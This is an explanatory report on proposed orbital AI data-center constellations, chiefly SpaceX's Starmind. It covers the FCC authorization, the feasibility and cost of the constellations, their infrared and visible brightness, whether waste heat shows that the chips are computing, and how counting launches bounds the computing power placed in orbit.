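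The rack's weight is a problem too. Nvidia's earlier GB200 NVL72, which has the same number of processors, weighs about 1.36 tonnes, roughly two-thirds of AI1's implied mass. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia presented a redesign for space called Kyber Galaxy. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) describes it as a version of Vera Rubin that Nvidia and SpaceX designed together. Other AI spacecraft might also use it, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). If they do, satellites from different owners could carry nearly identical computers and give off similar amounts of heat, which would make attribution harder.

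### What the FCC authorized

The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind on November 25, 2026, in order DA 26-1273. The order permits up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. The upper limit is about half the highest altitude SpaceX had requested. MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026) reports six permitted altitude ranges, in sun-synchronous orbits and orbits tilted 30 degrees. It compares the one million permitted satellites with the roughly 9,800 working satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation.

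SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four, which Smith lists in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The last two columns below are calculations, and the power column assumes the original 120-kilowatt average.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average added per year since last deadline | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
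| November 25, 2033 | 1 | – | 120 kW |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 12 GW |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 | 60 GW |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 120 GW |

SpaceX could meet the first deadline with one prototype. Canales (2026) notes in *Starmind* that the company did not have to post a bond, so it would lose no deposit if it stopped there.

According to Canales, the FCC's order accepted SpaceX's plan for preventing debris only below 600 kilometers, where thin air drags dead satellites down fairly quickly. All four groups in SpaceX's representative layout orbit higher than that, so the company presumably needs further approval before it can build the constellation it described. The FCC also postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may leave some dead satellites in high orbits or in orbits around the Sun. If it allows orbits around the Sun, retired data centers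 could clutter the view of telescopes that search for asteroids.

An FCC authorization is mainly permission to use radio. Starmind will send its data by laser through Starlink, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that the satellites may use radio only as a backup and in emergencies. Smith reports that the FCC considers effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX had acknowledged in its March reply that infrared telescopes can detect the satellites' waste heat and that there are no widely accepted standards for such emissions. It promised to develop guidelines with the National Science Foundation.

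### Competing constellations

The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, according to Smith. Five are American and need the FCC's approval. The FCC has approved only SpaceX's application and is still reviewing others, according to David (2026), in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*.

The rocket company Blue Origin proposes 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise, and the startup Cowboy Space proposes 20,000 under the name Stampede. Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000. It has also described a future satellite, Starcloud-3, that would produce 200 kilowatts and weigh three tonnes. In the table below, a dash marks a figure that is undisclosed or unclear.

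| | Starmind (SpaceX) | Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Stampede (Cowboy Space) | Starcloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 1,000,000 | 51,600 | 20,000 | Up to 88,000 |
| Altitude | 500–1,002 km | 500–1,800 km | – | 600–850 km |
| Type of orbit | Sun-synchronous and 30° | Sun-synchronous | – | Sun-synchronous |
| Power per satellite | 120 kW average at first, later 160–210 kW | – | – | 200 kW (Starcloud-3) |
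| Solar array | About 600 m² at first (calculated) | – | – | – |
| Radiator | Up to 110 m² | – | – | – |
| Mass per satellite | About 2 tonnes (calculated) | – | – | 3 tonnes (Starcloud-3) |

These gaps make it harder to compare a satellite's heat with its owner's claims. An observer who measures 200 kilowatts from a Starcloud-3 satellite could check that against a published figure, but the table has no such figure for a Sunrise satellite.

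### Many small satellites or one large structure

Starcloud has followed the rest of the industry by replacing its plan for a four-kilometer structure with one for tens of thousands of satellites. Crews or robots would have to assemble the large structure in orbit, where nobody has assembled anything close to that size. A factory can mass-produce small satellites and test them on the ground, a rocket can carry dozens at a time, and if one fails, the owner loses only that satellite. SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, which it expects to produce thousands of AI satellites, starting as soon as late 2027.

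The main drawback of a swarm is communication. Cables can connect all the chips in a single structure, but satellites in a swarm have to exchange data by laser. A task that needs thousands of chips at once therefore suits Google's tight clusters better than satellites scattered around the planet. A task that fits on one satellite, such as answering a user's question with a trained model, avoids this problem. SpaceX mostly describes work of this kind, in which the satellite computes a result and sends it down through Starlink.

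Splitting the same computing power among many satellites hardly changes the total heat. Five gigawatts would take about 42,000 AI1 satellites, with about 25 square kilometers of solar array in total, compared with 16 square kilometers for Starcloud's structure. But the heat is much easier to recognize when it comes from one object. A one-meter telescope observing at 10 micrometers could see a four-kilometer structure as more than a dot from about 330,000 kilometers away, most of the way to the Moon, but a 70-meter satellite only from within about 6,000 kilometers. A Google-style cluster would blur into a single source at great distances.

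### Whether the plans can work

SpaceX argues that orbit solves the main problem for data centers on the ground, finding enough electricity. A satellite can draw on near-constant sunlight without waiting for a connection to the grid. It also needs no fans, chillers or cooling towers, and SpaceX expects to cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten. In its March reply to the FCC, the company called solar-powered orbital data centers the most cost-effective way to build computing infrastructure.

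The saving on cooling is small. Google reports that all overhead in its data centers, including cooling, adds only about 9 percent to the power that the computers use. Access to electricity is a stronger argument for orbit, because a company that cannot get a grid connection for years may pay more for computing elsewhere.

Amazon, whose Leo satellites compete with Starlink, told the FCC that SpaceX's application was speculative and that the company was unlikely to deploy the system. SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself by also calling the plan a threat to competition. In its authorization, the FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense.

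Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed the application, but much of his argument relies on SpaceX's own numbers. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year and says this will take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Starship is SpaceX's largest rocket and had reached orbit only twice when he wrote. According to Jin, one Starship should carry 30 to 50 satellites. Even at 50 per flight, 145 launches would deliver about 7,250 satellites a year, or 0.9 gigawatts at AI1's original power.

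Regulators could approve more launches, and SpaceX has increased its launch rate quickly before. SpaceX also told the FCC that it would begin with far fewer than the maximum of one million satellites. A large shortfall in the next few years would therefore not prove the whole idea wrong, but the million should be read as an upper limit instead of a forecast.

#### Weight

The promised mass is at least as ambitious as the launch rate. If AI1's radiator weighed as much per kilowatt as the one that cools the space station's power equipment, it would weigh more than six tonnes for the original 120 kilowatts, about three times the implied mass of the entire satellite. It could be lighter, because a hotter panel sheds more heat per square meter and a two-tonne satellite that lasts five years does not need the heavy construction of a station built for astronauts. But even at the station radiator's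 mass per square meter, 110 square meters would weigh 1.9 tonnes, leaving almost nothing for the computers. SpaceX needs a radiator several times lighter, and Quartz reports that AI1's will also have spare pumping loops and shielding against tiny meteoroids, which add weight.

#### Broken chips

On the ground, a technician can replace a failed processor in minutes, but a satellite's owner has to work around the failure or lose the satellite's computing. Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model in 2024 gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. The training used 16,384 H100 chips, and problems with the chips or their memory interrupted it about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, a satellite with 72 chips would have about six such problems a year. A restart would fix many of them, and the owner could include spare chips. Radiation would probably cause more problems, though Google's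 beam test suggests that it need not ruin the chips within five years.

#### Cost

Canales reviewed four independent cost models, whose estimates for computing in orbit range from about 1.5 to more than three times the cost of equivalent capacity on Earth. The launch prices companies say they need also vary widely. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launching a data center could cost about as much per kilowatt as powering one on Earth if launch prices fall to $200 a kilogram, which they think could happen by the mid-2030s. Starcloud's early calculations used $30 a kilogram, but Canales notes that the company's chief executive cited $500 in March 2026.

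The cost of launching a kilowatt of computing depends on the launch price per kilogram and the satellite's mass per kilowatt. The table below gives this cost for AI1's promised 70 kilowatts per tonne and for a heavier satellite with 25 kilowatts per tonne. The highest launch price is about the cost per kilogram of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest rocket in regular service.

| Launch price per kilogram | 70 kW per tonne | 25 kW per tonne |
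|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2,900 | $8,000 |
| $500 | $7,100 | $20,000 |
| $1,500 | $21,000 | $60,000 |

Five years of electricity for one kilowatt costs about $2,200 on the ground, at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Saving that money by using sunlight in orbit does not quite cover the launch, even in the cheapest case in the table. An orbital data center also avoids a larger cost, that of land, buildings, power equipment and cooling plants. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The remaining $15 billion to $25 billion is $15,000 to $25,000 per kilowatt.

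Including electricity, the owner of an orbital data center could save at most about $17,000 to $27,000 per kilowatt. At $500 a kilogram and 70 kilowatts per tonne, launch would cost $7,100 per kilowatt, leaving $10,000 to $20,000 for the solar array, the radiator and the rest of the spacecraft. Mass production might make it possible to build them for that amount. At $1,500 a kilogram, launch alone would cost most or all of the saving, and with the heavier satellite even $500 a kilogram would leave little or nothing. These figures also hold only if the chips last as long in orbit as on the ground. Since chips are the largest expense in both places, losing even a fifth of them early would cost about $7,000 per kilowatt, roughly as much as the $7,100 launch.

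The pilot fleet that Canales considers possible would still be far larger than anything that has flown. A thousand AI1 satellites would shed at least 120 megawatts of heat, about 1,700 times as much as the space station's two main cooling loops can remove.

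## How bright an orbital data center is, and whether its heat shows that it is computing

We can estimate how bright SpaceX's AI1 satellite would look to an infrared telescope from its power use and radiator area. Its computers draw 150 kilowatts at peak, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026) gives its radiator area as 110 square meters. These numbers also help with the harder problem of telling whether a satellite's chips are working or idle.

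### One AI1 satellite

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the temperature the radiator needs to shed 150 kilowatts. With an emissivity of 0.9 and no absorbed heat, the panel has to reach 404 K (131 °C) if it emits from one face, or 340 K (67 °C) if it emits from both. Emission from both faces is more plausible, because 404 K is just above the range Turyshev considers practical. The earlier allowances for absorbed heat and a partly blocked view would raise the two-faced panel's temperature to about 372 K, but the calculations below use 340 K for simplicity.

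Seen face on from 1,000 kilometers, that radiator has a brightness of about 58,000 janskys at 10 micrometers. At this wavelength, the star Vega is about 40 janskys and the red supergiant Betelgeuse about 5,000. CW Leonis, a dying star surrounded by warm dust, is one of the brightest in the sky at this wavelength, at roughly 40,000 to 50,000 janskys. If AI1 were in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers away, its radiator would be about as bright as Vega, at 45 janskys.

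The 600-square-meter solar array is cooler than the radiator but brighter, because it is more than five times as large. If it absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight and radiates from both faces the energy it does not turn into electricity, it settles at about 313 K. At that temperature, it has a brightness of about 220,000 janskys when seen face on from 1,000 kilometers.

No observer would see both panels face-on, because engineers turn radiators edge-on to the Sun. In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) assume a radiator with two 110-square-meter faces, edge-on both to the Sun and to the ground directly below. In an orbit along the line between day and night, the faces point forward and backward along the satellite's path. An observer 1,000 kilometers from a satellite approaching at an altitude of 700 kilometers would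 see about two-thirds of the panel's area, which would give a brightness of 39,000 janskys.

### Measurements of ordinary satellites

Astronomers have already detected heat from much smaller satellites, even at wavelengths far from the peak of their emission. *Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites* (2024) reports that Starlink satellites crossing the South Pole Telescope's field of view averaged 0.9 janskys at a wavelength of 2 millimeters, scaled to a distance of 1,000 kilometers. That is near the low end of the paper's predicted range of 0.7 to 4.5 janskys for satellites at 300 K. AI1's radiator alone would reach about 23 janskys face on, if its coating emits as efficiently at 2 millimeters as at 10 micrometers.

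Astronomers have mostly relied on assumed values for the brightness of satellites at 10 micrometers. *On the Impact of Satellite Constellations on Astronomical Observations with ESO telescopes* (2020) assigned ordinary satellites 100 janskys, whether in sunlight or in Earth's shadow. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021), written for the European Southern Observatory, used the same value for a satellite 2,000 kilometers up. It concluded that VISIR, an infrared camera on the observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile, would easily detect the satellite in a single exposure. AI1's radiator would be about 145 times brighter than that satellite at the same distance.

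The assumed 100 janskys is probably too low even for current satellites. It corresponds to 1.2 square meters of perfectly emitting surface at 300 K, while the South Pole measurement implies about 4.3 square meters for a Starlink satellite.

### A one-gigawatt structure

A single facility that radiates one gigawatt of heat at 340 K would need 0.73 square kilometers of two-sided radiator. At AI1's output per square meter, it would also need four square kilometers of solar array. The table gives the brightness of each part at 10 micrometers, seen face on.

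| Distance | AI1 radiator | AI1 solar array | 1 GW radiator | 1 GW solar array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 58,000 Jy | 220,000 Jy | 390 million Jy | 1.4 billion Jy |
| 36,000 km (geostationary orbit) | 45 Jy | 170 Jy | 300,000 Jy | 1.1 million Jy |
| 384,000 km (the Moon) | 0.4 Jy | 1.5 Jy | 2,600 Jy | 9,800 Jy |

At the Moon's distance, the large facility's radiator would still look about half as bright as Betelgeuse and 26 times brighter than the satellite that VISIR could easily detect, so it would be bright enough to discover anywhere within that range. A single AI1 at the Moon's distance would be harder to find in a wide search, but a large telescope could detect it if astronomers knew where to point.

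### How bright the satellites look in visible light

Large solar arrays also reflect sunlight, so an observer might not need an infrared telescope. Astronomers measure visible brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which lower numbers mean brighter objects and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. Under a dark sky, the naked eye can see stars down to about magnitude 6. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites stay fainter than magnitude 7.

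Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, modeled three proposed constellations, treating every satellite as a matte sphere with a cross-section of 800 square meters that reflects a fifth of the light it receives. The spherical shape is a simplification, but the same method had reproduced the average brightness of early Starlink satellites. The table shows how many satellites would be above the horizon and brighter than magnitude 5 on a winter evening at 30 degrees latitude.

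| | Satellites in the model | Brighter than magnitude 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,198,120 | 98,000 |
| Blue Origin's Sunrise | 51,600 | 7,100 |
| Cowboy Space's Stampede | 20,000 | 1,700 |
| Stars, for comparison | – | About 500 |

The SpaceX total exceeds one million because the satellites listed for each orbit in a company filing add up to more than its stated total. The real satellites may be larger than the model assumes. In later filings, SpaceX mentioned a possible area of 1,500 square meters, Starcloud 1,320 and Cowboy Space 3,870. But good mitigation could make the satellites far fainter than a matte sphere.

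Jangid and colleagues used a more detailed model to predict the effect on the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began operating in 2025 and will photograph the southern sky repeatedly with a very wide camera. They simulated a year of its observations in six stages:

1. Pick out the exposures that satellites might cross.
2. Calculate the path of each satellite through those exposures.
3. Work out the positions of the satellite and the Sun in the observatory's sky.
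4. Calculate how much sunlight the satellite's body, solar array and radiator reflect toward the telescope.
5. Convert that light into the brightness of a streak.
6. Estimate how many pixels the streaks ruin.

With 998,240 satellites, up to 80 percent of the observatory's exposures would contain at least one sunlit streak on the worst nights, and about 20 percent would on average over the year. Mirror-like reflections from the solar arrays reached magnitude 2 to 4, and ordinary scattered light more often reached magnitude 6.

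The model assumes that each satellite needs 400 kilowatts, which implies about 1,700 square meters of solar array, nearly three times the area of AI1's. It may therefore overestimate the brightness of the first satellites, though its predictions may be closer for the larger ones SpaceX has mentioned. The assumption would cause a bigger problem in an infrared study, because the modeled radiator would have to run at about 435 K (161 °C) to shed 400 kilowatts.

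In *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, Geoffrey Marcy estimated the brightness of a five-gigawatt structure like Starcloud's abandoned design. He scaled up from Starlink satellites with 105 square meters of solar panel, which appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5. An array of 15 square kilometers has about 140,000 times the area, so it should be about 13 magnitudes brighter, between −5.5 and −7, which is several times brighter than Venus. From 550 kilometers away, the structure would span about 0.4 degrees, nearly the width of the full Moon, so people on the ground could see its shape without a telescope. The estimate assumes that the owner would control reflections as well as SpaceX does on Starlink.

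Even a well-darkened satellite in low orbit is easy to detect in visible light while the Sun shines on it. In *Large or bright satellite constellations*, Hainaut (2026) calculated how visible satellites would be to a camera on the Very Large Telescope. After allowing for their motion, the faintest low-orbit satellite in his simulation was still about 400,000 times brighter than the faintest star the camera could record. With a million satellites, an average of more than eight would cross a five-minute exposure taken straight up more than an hour after the end of twilight.

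Making a satellite darker in visible light can make it brighter in the infrared. A black coating absorbs sunlight that a white one would reflect, and the satellite emits the extra energy as heat. A mirror-like film that reflects the sunlight away from Earth avoids this.

None of these visible-light studies models the satellites' heat, though Boley and colleagues warn that it could affect infrared observations, even when the satellites are in Earth's shadow. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* calls 100 kilowatts of infrared emission "a major headache for infrared astronomy." The 2021 report to the European Southern Observatory predicted little effect from the constellations of its time. It estimated that satellites would affect 0.005 percent of VISIR's frames, because the camera covers a tiny patch of sky and takes very short exposures. Astronomers also combine many frames,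 which removes an occasional streak. That prediction may not hold for a million much brighter satellites, especially for telescopes with wide fields of view.

### Total heat is the same whether or not the chips run

Measuring all of AI1's heat would not show whether it was computing, because its solar cells would radiate any energy the chips didn't use. The next table shows where 150 kilowatts of electricity goes when AI1 is computing and when it is not. It counts only sunlight that the array absorbs.

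| | Chips running | Chips idle |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed | 735 kW | 735 kW |
| Heat leaving the array | 585 kW | 735 kW |
| Heat leaving the radiator | 150 kW | 0 kW |
| Array temperature | 313 K (40 °C) | 331 K (58 °C) |
| Radiator temperature | 340 K (67 °C) | About 233 K (−40 °C) |

The idle radiator's temperature assumes that each face absorbs 150 watts per square meter from outside, an amount the heat totals leave out.

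Total heat therefore measures the area of the solar collector and puts an upper limit on how much computing the satellite could do. An observer who worked out that AI1's array covered 600 square meters would know that it could generate 150 kilowatts at the reported rating, or about 220 kilowatts with cells that were 27 percent efficient. A much larger computer would need another source of power. The satellite could also be using far less electricity than its array can generate, and its total heat would be the same.

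### Comparing the radiator with the solar array

The distribution of heat does depend on whether the chips are running. In the example above, the radiator is 27 degrees warmer than the array when the computer is working and about 98 degrees colder when it is idle. The contrast between the radiator and the parts around it could therefore show whether electrical equipment is running.

A sensor close enough to resolve the two parts could compare their temperatures directly. A one-meter telescope 1,000 kilometers away could begin to distinguish the parts of a 70-meter satellite. From geostationary distance, the satellite would appear as a single dot, and an observer would have to work out the two temperatures from its brightness at several wavelengths.

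How much the brightness changes when the chips stop also depends on the viewing angle. If the panels point as Jangid and colleagues assume, an inspection satellite following AI1 in the same orbit would see the radiator almost face-on and the array almost edge-on. It would record a drop of more than 85 percent in brightness at 10 micrometers. For an observer who saw both panels at 45 degrees, the cooling of the radiator and the warming of the array would nearly cancel out, and the brightness at 10 micrometers would change by only a few percent.

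Some designs would make the comparison harder. In the 16-megawatt satellite that Gaalema and colleagues propose, the solar cells and the radiator are on opposite sides of the same panels. When the chips stop, less heat enters the panel at the back and more stays in the cells at the front. An observer can see only one side at a time, so an outsider would need two sensors or have to watch one side for changes over time.

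### What observers have measured

Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues, in *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, checked a remote measurement of a satellite's temperature against the satellite's own sensors. They searched old images from the WISE infrared survey, which observed at four wavelengths and captured satellites passing through the telescope's view. They found more than 300 satellites and rocket bodies in geosynchronous orbits, which take a day to complete and are as far from Earth as geostationary orbits.

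Researchers fitted a single temperature to the brightness WISE had recorded in its four bands for one communications satellite. The result agreed, within the margin of error, with temperature readings the operator provided from the same period. The satellite's front was in shadow when WISE observed it, and a heater had just come on to keep the electronics from getting too cold. The measurement was therefore good evidence that the satellite still had power, but it did not show whether the communications equipment was working.

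Caddy and colleagues used only one temperature for the whole satellite because the uncertainties at WISE's two longest wavelengths were too large to separate a warm part from a cool one. Analyzing a data center would require separating the two.

After NASA lost contact with a science satellite called IMAGE, Hall and colleagues observed it in the infrared with a 3.6-meter telescope on Maui. Demars, Packard and colleagues report in *High-Fidelity Simulation of Dynamic Thermal Satellite Signatures with MuSES* that the team could not tell from the heat whether IMAGE was fully operating or in standby, because the temperature difference was too small. AI1 should be an easier target, since it would move a fifth of its absorbed energy from one large panel to another, but no one has yet made this measurement on a computer of that size.

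### What researchers have only simulated

Caddy and colleagues also modeled a satellite with one hot part and one cool part, seen as a single dot by a telescope similar to WISE. They found that eight narrow filters between 3 and 20 micrometers could distinguish temperatures about 100 degrees apart if the signal was 10 times the noise, which might take 10 seconds of exposure. Distinguishing temperatures about 10 degrees apart, a difference they associate with changes in the flow of electrical power, required a signal more than 1,000 times the noise and about five minutes of exposure.

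AI1's differences of 27 and 98 degrees lie within or near that range, so a dedicated telescope might recognize a working radiator within minutes. The idle case could be harder than you would expect from its 98-degree difference, because a cold radiator emits little light compared with the warm array. The observer would also need to know roughly how the satellite's parts were oriented, because orientation affects how much light each part contributes.

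Demars and colleagues simulated a 30 by 10 by 10 centimeter satellite with either 3 watts of electronics running or none. In low orbit, the working satellite's solar panels were up to 10 °C warmer. But the difference in infrared brightness was small when viewed from Earth's direction, because most of the surface was shiny metal that emitted little heat and reflected its surroundings. In a geostationary case, the difference was much larger for an observer facing the sunlit side.

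The simulation may exaggerate the difference between working and idle satellites. In it, the solar cells keep 63 percent of the sunlight as heat, after subtracting the 28 percent they convert to electricity. If that 63 percent stays fixed when the electricity goes unused, the calculation leaves out some of the idle satellite's energy. In reality the unused energy would warm the cells, so the working satellite would not be warmer overall.

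Packard, Canull and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity study on the EO/IR signature of orbiting satellites using MuSES*, used the same software to test how design choices affect a satellite's heat. They found that solar-cell efficiency, battery charging and heat from internal equipment all change a satellite's surface temperatures and infrared signature. Someone observing an unfamiliar satellite would have to estimate all three.

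*Dynamic Electro-Optical/Infrared Satellite Signature Prediction with High-Fidelity Thermal Simulation* (Packard, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. In its simulations, switching a communications satellite on or off changed the satellite's brightness enough for telescopes about a meter across to detect, even against a realistic sky. Packard works for the company that sells the simulation software, and he leaves heat pipes and active cooling to future work. An orbital data center depends on active cooling to carry heat from its chips to a separate radiator, which should make the difference between on and off easier to see than in the satellites simulated so far.

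### Observing in Earth's shadow

The main difficulty disappears in shadow, where a satellite has no sunlight to absorb. Its solar array cools within minutes, and its computer can keep running only on batteries. If AI1 kept drawing its average of 120 kilowatts, its radiator would stay near 321 K. An array that had cooled to 200 K would be only about a third as bright as the radiator at 10 micrometers, with both seen face on. If the chips were off, the radiator would cool too, and the whole satellite would fade.

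While the data center is in Earth's shadow, an observer could estimate how much power its batteries are supplying by taking the total heat it radiates and subtracting the energy absorbed from Earth and the heat left over from the sunlit part of the orbit.

Many of the proposed satellites would give observers this opportunity, including about half of SpaceX's, which would enter shadow on every orbit. Boley and colleagues calculate that even satellites following the line between day and night pass through shadow during part of the year if they orbit below about 1,400 kilometers, because Earth's axis is tilted. Owners could avoid revealing their battery use by pausing the computers in shadow, but a paused satellite would look the same as an idle one.

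### What the heat cannot show

A warm radiator shows only that something on board is using power. Radar and communications satellites also need radiators, because their transmitters turn part of their electricity into heat. Caddy and colleagues describe observations from Maui of 10 geosynchronous satellites with apparent temperatures between 40 and 200 °C. The observers attributed the hottest readings to antennas facing Earth. An owner could also make an idle computer appear to be computing by warming its radiator with electric heaters.

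Radio emissions could help separate some of these cases. A radar sends out strong radio pulses that a receiver can pick up, while a data center can send its results through narrow laser beams. A large, steadily warm radiator with no detected radio emissions would therefore be more likely to belong to a computer, but it could still belong to a transmitter that was switched off or a machine that used its power for something else.

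An observer also cannot tell from the heat what the chips are computing, because training a language model, answering users' questions and breaking codes can all use the same chips at the same power. Power alone is also not enough to calculate the amount of computing, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

Changes in heat output over time might offer clues, since some tasks run steadily and others follow users' daily habits. But the cooling system smooths out rapid changes. If AI1's radiator and coolant together had the heat capacity of half a tonne of aluminum, they would take about four minutes to adjust most of the way to a change in power. Pauses of a second or two between steps of a calculation would disappear, leaving only slower changes such as a job starting or ending.

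## Watching launches and counting the mass sent to orbit

Every computer now in space left Earth on a rocket, and rockets are much easier to detect than data centers. Each rocket can lift only a limited mass, so an outsider who counts launches can estimate the most computing power that anyone could have put into orbit, even without finding the computers.

### How observers detect a launch

A Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX uses most, releases about 10 gigawatts in its exhaust at liftoff, and Starship releases more than 100. Most of this power goes into the motion of the gas, which is also hot enough to shine in the infrared. Hafemeister puts a missile's plume at 100 megawatts, about 800 times the power of an AI1 satellite's computers.

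Water vapor and carbon dioxide in a rocket's plume glow strongly at wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers. The same gases in the atmosphere absorb that light, so the ground looks dark to a satellite observing at those wavelengths. The plume stands out once the rocket climbs above the thickest air.

The US Space Force watches for plumes with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which has six satellites in geostationary orbit and sensors on other satellites that pass high over the Arctic. Its successor is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared. Russia uses its Tundra satellites to detect plumes, and China uses its Huoyan satellites. These governments rarely publish what they detect, but civilian weather satellites sometimes capture plumes.

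Ground radars can follow the rocket itself once it rises above their horizon. A rocket 1,000 kilometers from the radar must climb to about 80 kilometers to do so. Rockets also make infrasound, sound too low for people to hear. An international network of stations built to detect nuclear tests can record it thousands of kilometers away, though it takes almost an hour to travel 1,000 kilometers.

Most launches are not secret. Operators warn pilots and ships to stay away from areas where rocket stages may fall, and spectators gather near the launch site. *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026) reports that people on the Texas coast heard the sonic boom of a returning Starship booster.

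Hobbyists and astronomers combine this information into public logs. When nobody has announced a launch time, Christy estimates it in *2026a* (2026) by tracing the satellite's path over the ground back to the launch site. He takes most orbits from the US military's public catalog and adds some secret ones from amateur observations.

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps one of the most widely used launch logs, Jonathan's Space Pages. Its *Satellite statistics* lists 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025 and 226 in 2026 up to about late September, a pace now close to one a day. Dexter (2026), in *В августе 2026 года ракеты стартовали почти каждый день*, a Russian news report, counts 26 orbital launches in August 2026, half of them by Falcon 9.

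### Kilograms per kilowatt

To turn a launch log into a limit on computing, an observer needs to know how much satellite mass each kilowatt of computing requires. The table divides a data center satellite into four parts and gives light, middle and heavy estimates for each.

| Part | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their racks | 3 kg/kW | 11 kg/kW | 20 kg/kW |
| Solar array | 8 kg/kW | 18 kg/kW | 32 kg/kW |
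| Radiator | 3 kg/kW | 6 kg/kW | 25 kg/kW |
| Structure, propulsion and the rest | 4 kg/kW | 9 kg/kW | 19 kg/kW |
| Total | 18 kg/kW | 44 kg/kW | 96 kg/kW |

**Chips.** Nvidia's GB200 rack has a mass of 1.36 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, which works out to about 11 kilograms per kilowatt. The light and heavy values are the ends of the range Turyshev allows for packaging and cooling the computers in a 100-kilowatt satellite.

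**Solar array.** The light and middle values come from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by the research organization Forethought. The middle value assumes an array like that of Starlink V3, SpaceX's newest internet satellite. Both include extra cells to offset the loss of about a third of the array's output over five years. The heavy value uses Gaalema and colleagues' estimate that the V3 array produces only 50 watts per kilogram, compared with Forethought's 91.

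**Radiator.** Forethought calculates the light and middle values for carbon-fiber panels that nobody has yet flown. The heavy value multiplies Turyshev's 2,500 square meters per megawatt by 10 kilograms per square meter, the top of his range for panel weight.

**Everything else.** The light and heavy values are again the ends of Turyshev's range for a 100-kilowatt satellite. He also describes a cluster of 20 such satellites in which everything except the solar arrays, batteries and radiators has a mass of 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Subtracting 11 kilograms per kilowatt for the racks gives the middle value of 9.

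Forethought's figures leave out power for pumps and conversion. Adding Turyshev's 25 percent allowance for them would raise the middle total to about 50 kilograms, close to the 49 he calculates for his cluster.

### From kilograms to launches

Forethought's slower scenario shows how to get from mass to launches. It assumes that SpaceX has 18 Starships in 2031 and that each flies every six days, which makes 1,095 launches in a year. Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship to carry 150 tonnes, so the fleet could lift about 164,000 tonnes. It estimates that this would deliver about 4 gigawatts of computing, which implies 41 kilograms per kilowatt:

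power = launches × payload per launch / mass per kilowatt

The result depends heavily on the last term. The next table keeps the 150-tonne payload and changes only the satellite design.

| Design | Mass per kilowatt | Mass per gigawatt | Starship launches per gigawatt | Power from 1,095 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaalema and colleagues' 16-megawatt satellite | 9.4 kg | 9,400 t | 63 | 17.5 GW |
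| SpaceX's promise for AI1 | 14 kg | 14,300 t | 95 | 11.5 GW |
| Forethought's slower scenario | 41 kg | 41,000 t | 274 | 4 GW |
| Heavy estimate above | 96 kg | 96,000 t | 640 | 1.7 GW |

SpaceX's own plans suggest that the second row's 11.5 gigawatts is optimistic. At the promised two tonnes each, the 30 to 50 AI1 satellites planned for each Starship would weigh only 60 to 100 tonnes. Starship may not have room for more, the intended orbits may reduce its payload, or the satellites may be heavier than promised. If 30 to 50 of them together weighed 150 tonnes, each would weigh 3 to 5 tonnes, or 25 to 42 kilograms per kilowatt. In each case, 1,095 launches would deliver 3.9 to 6.6 gigawatts, much closer to Forethought's estimate than to 11.5.

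### What a hidden 100 megawatts would weigh

An owner who wanted 100 megawatts of secret computing in orbit would need about 830 AI1 satellites or the equivalent. According to Jonathan's Space Pages, all the payloads launched in 2025 together weighed 3,194 tonnes. The table compares the hidden facility's mass with that total. The last two columns assume that the owner builds the facility over five years, the satellite lifetime Forethought uses, and then replaces a fifth of it every year.

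| Design | Mass of 100 MW | Share of 2025 payload mass | Mass per year over five years | Share of 2025 payload mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaalema and colleagues | 940 t | 29% | 190 t | 6% |
| AI1 as promised | 1,430 t | 45% | 290 t | 9% |
| Forethought's slower scenario | 4,100 t | 129% | 820 t | 26% |
| Heavy estimate | 9,600 t | 301% | 1,900 t | 60% |

Payloads launched in 2026 through about late September weighed 2,121 tonnes, a pace of roughly 2,900 tonnes a year. By Forethought's figure, everything ever launched, counting the Space Shuttle orbiters once per flight, would amount to only about 1.1 gigawatts of data centers.

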